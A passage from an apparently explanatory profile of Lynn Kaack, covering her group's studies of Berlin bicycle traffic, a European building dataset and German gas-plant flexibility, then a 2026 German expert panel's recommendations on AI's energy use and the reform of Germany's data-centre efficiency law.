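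Researchers have begun to work on this. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) weighs the energy that AI uses against the emissions it could help avoid and reaches the conclusion in its title, but notes that the benefits of AI for adaptation remain uncertain and lack empirical evidence. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) draws on Kaack's categories to classify harmful uses, from fossil fuel extraction to climate misinformation. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) extends the three categories to effects on people, and notes that system-level effects on the environment still receive little attention. Kaack's scheme has thus become a common way to classify AI's effects, though its third category, system-level effects, remains mostly unquantified.

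### Berlin's bicycles

The group's empirical studies address narrower questions, such as how many people cycle on each street in Berlin. The city needs this information to decide where cycle lanes would help the most people, but its permanent counters cover only a few streets.

In *From counting stations to city-wide estimates*, Kaiser, Klein and Kaack (2025) tried to estimate bicycle traffic across a whole city from counts at a limited number of locations. Silke Kaiser was a doctoral student at the Hertie School, and Nadja Klein worked at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used 20 permanent counting locations and 12 where the city had counted on individual days. They added 257 variables on factors such as weather, holidays, nearby shops, car traffic and shared bicycles, as well as trips that cyclists had recorded with the sports app Strava. The data covered parts of 2019 and 2022,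 which largely avoided the pandemic.

They trained the model on all but one of the permanent counter locations, predicted the bicycle counts at the one left out, and repeated this for each location. This imitates the real task of predicting traffic on a street that has never had a counter. They compared machine learning methods and chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They then tested how much it would help to have someone count cyclists at the new location on ten random days of the year.

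| Method | Average error, daily count | Relative error, daily count | Average error, yearly mean | Relative error, yearly mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other locations | 2,398 bicycles | 64% | 2,398 bicycles | 64% |
| Model without local counts | 1,512 bicycles | 37% | 1,343 bicycles | 34% |
| Model with ten days of local counts | 642 bicycles | 20% | 417 bicycles | 12% |

The relative error scales each prediction error by the size of the predicted and actual counts, so quiet streets matter as much as busy ones. Without local counts, the model did well at more than half of the locations, but at some the relative error exceeded 80%, and the researchers could not find out why. When they mapped part of the city, the model often predicted similar traffic on neighbouring streets and missed the highest values, so a planner could not rely on it to choose between two parallel streets.

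The ten days of counting are therefore the most useful result. They cost little compared with a permanent counter and work much better combined with the other data than alone. To reduce the relative error to 20%, a city would need about nine days of counts with data from the other locations, or 14 without. Counting on single days also worked better than counting for whole weeks, probably because single days capture more of the seasons.

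Berlin's permanent counters tend to be near the centre, on busy roads with some kind of cycle lane. The test therefore provides little evidence about quiet residential streets in the suburbs, where the errors could be larger. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged this bias and that results from Berlin may not apply to other cities. Kaack knew the latter difficulty from her truck counts in Brazil.

### Two hundred million buildings

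Buildings accounted for 31% of the world's final energy use in 2019. A government that wants to subsidise insulation needs to know which buildings are old and how large they are. In Europe, this information was scattered across many national and regional websites.

Nikola Milojevic-Dupont, with whom Kaack had written about buildings in 2019, led the team that compiled the building dataset *EUBUCCO v0.1* (Milojevic-Dupont, Wagner and colleagues, 2023). Kaack and Creutzig were among the 11 authors, and the project was based mainly at Creutzig's two institutions. The team combined some 50 government datasets with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. They retrieved 190,387 files in seven formats, some only after asking the owners, and converted everything to a common structure. The dataset covers about 202 million buildings in the 27 EU countries and Switzerland.

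Every building in the database has a ground plan, but only 73% have a height, 46% a type (residential or not) and 24% a year of construction. The missing years are a serious gap for energy policy because a building's age gives a good first indication of how well it holds heat. The gaps also vary by country. Spain and the Netherlands have construction years for nearly all their buildings and Germany has practically none, so a comparison of the age of European housing based on the database would mostly reflect how open each country's land registry is.

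Some datasets measure building height to the top of the roof and others to its lower edge. For Spain, the team had only the number of floors, which it multiplied by 2.5 metres, warning that this probably underestimates the height of many buildings. Milojevic-Dupont and colleagues suggested that machine learning could fill in missing values in later versions of the database. He and Kaack had already worked on such a method in a 2020 study, which predicted building heights from the form of the surrounding city. The database's main achievement so far is patient clerical work, which provides data for training such models.

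### How flexibly German gas plants run

Wind and solar power vary with the weather, so a grid that depends on them needs other plants that can start and stop quickly. Energy models usually assume, based on gas plants' size and technology, that they can do this. *Flexibility of German gas-fired generation* (Fusar Bassini, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined how the plants actually operated. Kaack supervised the study with her Hertie School colleague Lion Hirth.

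They had hourly output from 2019 to 2023 for 49 generating units of at least 100 megawatts, which together supply more than 60% of Germany's gas power. They trained a neural network to predict whether each unit would be off, partly on or fully on over the next 24 hours. During training, the network learned eight numbers for each unit that summarized how it typically ran. They then grouped units with similar numbers. They left out age, owner and technology at this stage, so the groups reflect only how the units ran.

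Twenty-four units were "peakers", which run mainly when electricity is scarce and expensive. The other 25 ran much more steadily. Most of these supply heat as well as electricity, and many belong to municipal utilities that have to keep homes warm. A smaller group belongs mainly to industrial companies, and half of its units burn gas left over from steelmaking.

To test this difference, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each group's weekly output up to June 2021, then applied it to the following two and a half years, when gas prices rose steeply during the energy crisis. The model's squared error grew about fourfold for the peakers, because they reacted to the new prices. It grew by only about a fifth to a third for the steadier units, which ran much as before. The steadier units also produced 83% of the sample's power in hours when demand was low and prices were negative, when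 the grid needs gas plants to switch off.

Another of the study's comparisons is less convincing. The peakers changed their output by up to 5.7 or 6.0 megawatts a minute on average, close to the 6.7 that models assume for gas. The two steadier groups changed theirs by only up to 3.2 and 2.6, nearer to the 2.0 assumed for coal. But the steadier units are also much smaller, which limits the change that hourly data can show. The average municipal unit has a capacity of 213 megawatts, so even going from zero to full power would show as at most 213/60, or about 3.6 megawatts a minute. Relative to capacity, the municipal units changed output about as fast as the peakers, at roughly 1.5% a minute. Only the industrial group was clearly slower, at 1.1%.

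This correction supports the study's point that the obstacle is often economic rather than technical. Over half of the steadier units do not sell most of their power on the exchange, so its prices give them little reason to respond. Fusar Bassini and colleagues recommended reviewing the rules for combined heat and power and the grid fees that reward factories for steady consumption. They did not estimate how much each rule contributes. New rules alone may achieve little in winter, because unless the city has another source of heat, a plant that heats a district has to keep running at any power price.

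## Advice to governments and her roles in 2026

Kaack already belonged to the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence while she worked in Zurich, according to *Lynn H. Kaack*, a Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung biography from those years. Austria's innovation ministry had set up the expert group in 2017 to advise it on the opportunities and risks of both technologies.

Kaack's next advisory work was *Climate Change and AI: Recommendations for Government Action*, which covered how governments could help AI serve climate policy and limit the harm it does. Climate Change AI released it on 8 November 2021, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Kaack wrote it for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, with Rolnick, Donti and Peter Clutton-Brock, a co-founder of the Centre for AI & Climate in Britain. They recommended that governments promote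 open data standards, build data portals, fund research and its use in practice, and make climate change a central concern of their AI strategies. Open data would help fill data gaps like the one Kaack had found in freight.

Kaack served on the eight-member committee for a workshop on AI and climate at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Such committees normally plan the programme and choose the speakers, but do not make recommendations. The National Academies' *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI* lists climate modellers, an AI analyst from the city of San José and a sustainability director at Microsoft among the members. Kaack was the only member from a school of public policy.

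### The German panel

In March 2025, the German environment ministry convened five researchers to advise the government on AI's development and environmental effects, according to the Hertie School's *Lynn Kaack advises federal officials on AI and sustainability* (2026). Two of them, Kaack and Strubell, already knew each other from their papers on AI and emissions. The other three were Udit Gupta, a computer engineer at Cornell Tech in New York; Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder); and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of AI at the University of Bonn. The group presented its findings to the environment minister, Carsten Schneider.

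Their April 2026 paper, *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy* (Gupta, Hacker and colleagues, 2026), makes 30 recommendations in four groups. It uses the three kinds of impact from Kaack's 2022 paper. Its central claim is that sustainable AI and a competitive economy support each other.

The first group of proposals is based on how German industry uses AI. The main uses, such as predicting when a machine will need repair or spotting faulty parts, mostly require small models built for one task. These use little electricity and can run on modest hardware. Kaack's studies of Berlin's cyclists and Germany's gas plants used models of this kind. Language models that reason at length before they answer are at the other extreme. The panel cites the AI Energy Score, a project that compares models' energy use. It found that reasoning models use on average 30 times as much energy as models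 that don't reason. For some models, the factor was between 150 and 700.

The panel therefore asked for dedicated funding for specialised models, and for partnerships in which companies pool their data without revealing trade secrets. One technique is federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, not the raw data. A pump manufacturer with records of 50 breakdowns could then use a model trained on several hundred.

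The case for small models is strong for narrow tasks such as fault detection, but weaker as a forecast of where AI is heading. The panel cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current language models was unlikely to produce significantly more powerful ones. General-purpose models have become far more capable since then, so the survey is poor support for the suggestion that the next breakthrough may come from elsewhere.

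### Transparency about models and their uses

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy used for training. Only the authorities can see the figures, and only on request. Evidence is growing that inference, the everyday running of a finished model, uses more energy over a model's life than training does, but the Act requires only indirect data on it. Gupta and colleagues want public figures, independent audits and a standard method of measurement that covers inference. They accept that publishing the figures could reveal something about a model's size to competitors, but think the public need for them matters more.

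They also want companies that use high-risk AI systems to describe how those uses affect emissions and water, in words if they have no numbers. Kaack had been asking for something like this since August 2021, when she and four CCAI colleagues sent the European Commission comments on its draft of the Act. She asked again in a 2025 policy brief with Hacker.

The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly because of dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so software that helps an oil company find new fields would probably not qualify. Yet fossil fuel extraction is the paper's own example of a harmful use. A further proposal is a central database in which companies that deploy public-facing models report what people use them for. This would close only part of the gap.

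The most unusual measure in this group is a right to use a "green model". A chatbot provider would have to let users choose its most energy-efficient suitable model as their default, and would normally have to keep reasoning off until the user turns it on. The precedent comes from Hacker's field, where EU law already requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The panel also wants people to be able to turn off AI features they never asked for, such as written summaries above search results.

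Suppose a plain answer takes one unit of energy and a reasoned one takes 30. A hundred questions would take 3,000 units with reasoning always on, but 680 if users switched it on for only 20 of them. A provider's software might select reasoning for only ten, which would reduce the total to 390. The panel recognized this possibility and allowed an exception if studies show that automatic selection saves significantly more energy than users' own choices. The savings depend on how well the software selects, which outsiders can't check without the energy figures that the panel wants companies to publish.

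### Data centres and the power grid

The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A perfect PUE is 1, and anything above that reflects energy used for cooling, lighting and other overheads. A data centre that uses 12 gigawatt-hours a year, 10 of them for computing, has a PUE of 1.2. If it grows to use 23 gigawatt-hours, 20 of them for computing, its PUE improves to 1.15 even though its electricity use almost doubles.

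For this reason the panel also wants operators to publish audited absolute figures covering a full year of operation. Better data would help planners too. Estimates of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2030 range from 210 to nearly 8,000 terawatt-hours, and research in the Netherlands found that data centres there ran at about a third of their capacity on average. If the same holds in Germany, operators may be asking for more grid capacity than they need.

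The panel also wants operators to be required to add new renewable capacity to match their extra demand. A data centre that buys the whole output of an existing wind farm can call its power green, but the farm's previous customers then have to get theirs elsewhere. The panel also wants data centres to pay the full carbon price. An EU scheme compensates some industries for carbon costs in their electricity bills, and the panel opposes admitting data centres unless they meet very strict standards. It argues that cheap power during a building boom could lock in inefficient facilities for decades, and cites an initial assessment that found little risk of operators moving to places without a carbon price.

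These arguments are not always consistent. Gupta and colleagues note that renewables already supply 86% of the power for EU data centres, but by their own reasoning about wind farms, this figure is weak evidence about emissions. They also write that carbon pricing makes many reporting duties unnecessary, but they propose a long list of new ones and don't identify which of these could be dropped.

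The fourth group of proposals deals with access to the grid. Large data centres compete for connections with battery parks, wind and solar farms, charging stations and factories that want to switch to electricity. Waiting times are long, and Germany is reforming its first-come, first-served system. Giving data centres priority could delay projects that the energy transition depends on. The panel urged regulators to keep procedures fair and expand grid access for everyone. It also asked the government to commission a study of how German firms profit from data centres, since some sell gas-fired generators to data centres abroad and so have a stake in a less sustainable way of powering AI.

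### Sustainability and competitiveness

For companies that use AI, the panel's central claim is easy to accept, because a factory that replaces a large model with a small one pays for less computing and uses less electricity. If buyers could compare the energy use of models, suppliers would have a reason to compete on it. The panel adds that strict European standards for data centres could create a market for European wind power, batteries and other clean technology.

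Companies that build data centres take a different view, which Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, sets out in *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), its response to a draft reform of the national rules. Bitkom argues that those rules go well beyond EU law and that many operators can choose which country to build in. Because operators plan far ahead, they delay investment while the rules remain unsettled. Bitkom also argues that an obligation to add renewable capacity would complicate projects without a sure benefit for the climate. In a June statement, Bitkom (2026) warned that new investment could move abroad.

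Some of Bitkom's objections are technical. A data centre that runs 10 megawatts of computers with 2 megawatts of overhead has a PUE of 1.2. At half load the overhead might fall only to 1.5 megawatts, which raises the PUE to 1.3. Companies that rent out space can't control how quickly their customers fill it, which Bitkom reports often takes five years or more. It adds that strict limits encourage evaporative cooling, which saves electricity but uses a lot of water. The panel agrees that PUE is too narrow, but concludes that regulators should add measures of water and total energy use, while Bitkom wants limits that allow for low use and other operating conditions.

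Some evidence suggests that the limits are achievable. The government has published a register of data centres since August 2026, and *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) cites a German Environment Agency analysis in which just over a third already met future PUE requirements. However, the register contains only 485 of the roughly 2,000 German data centres with a connection above 100 kilowatts, and efficient operators may have been more willing to report.

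The two sides are partly discussing different companies. A machine builder can benefit from efficient AI whether or not a cloud company builds its next data centre near Frankfurt. The panel's claim is well supported for the machine builder but largely untested for the cloud company, because the evidence on relocation concerns carbon prices, not duties to reuse heat or build wind farms. The panel writes of a "genuine tension" between expanding data centres and the limits of grids, water and renewable power. Neither paper estimates how many projects the rules would drive away. Both sides consider carbon pricing effective, which makes it the most promising basis for compromise, although Bitkom thinks the existing system is enough.

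### The German law on data centres

The German rules come from the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. Reform of the act was under way before the panel published anything. LobbyControl, which campaigns for transparency in lobbying, dates a leaked ministry draft to 1 December 2025. The government wanted to cut national requirements back towards the EU minimum. It also had to finish putting an EU directive into national law after missing the October 2025 deadline.

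The cabinet adopted the bill on 24 June 2026. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that the government promised relief for operators and the opposition called the bill a step backwards. Section 11 of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) contains the main changes for data centres. In the table, "new" data centres are those that open from July 2026.

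| Requirement | Law of 2023 | Bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest PUE, existing data centres | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
| Highest PUE, new data centres | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years of opening |
| Reused energy, new data centres | 10%, rising to 20% for those opening from July 2028 | Same percentages, with wider exemptions |
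| Renewable share of electricity | 100% from 2027 | 100% from 2030 |

The exemptions from the quota for reused energy matter more than its percentages, which look unchanged. A data centre may fall below the quota if it is connected to a heat network, and it is exempt if its operator shows through a cost-benefit analysis that no reasonable connection exists. The quota would therefore put pressure mainly on operators that could connect to a network and choose not to. The panel had recommended no exemptions for sites that lack a heat network, so that companies would have to build where someone can use the heat. The renewable requirement applies to the yearly balance and doesn't oblige operators to add capacity.

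In July the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, welcomed the data-centre rules but asked that heat delivered directly to nearby factories or housing count too. Environmental groups wanted the government to keep the stricter law. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued in April that the reform would increase energy use and take Germany further from its climate targets. Bitkom still found the PUE limits impractical.

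The Bundestag held its first reading of the bill amending the Energy Efficiency Act in the night before 25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and industry were still divided when a committee heard experts in October. Later that month, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November. He noted that the government's data-centre strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from about two gigawatts to more than four by 2030.

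### Energy research and current posts

Kaack's group also takes part in AI-EFFECT, an EU-funded project to create a European facility for testing AI in the energy sector. Her team studies how regulation helps or hinders the use of AI in energy systems. This matters to grid operators because the AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. Gupta and colleagues wrote that companies adopt useful applications slowly partly because of legal uncertainty, for example about who is liable when a system fails. They added that each sector's own rules matter as well as those for AI.

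In April 2026 the Hertie School listed Kaack as an assistant professor, the same rank at which she joined in 2021. The panel's paper listed Climate Change AI as her second affiliation that month, and an undated page from the organisation names her as one of its three chairs. Her undated National Academies biography also lists her as an associated researcher at the Einstein Center Digital Future, a Berlin centre for research on digitalisation.
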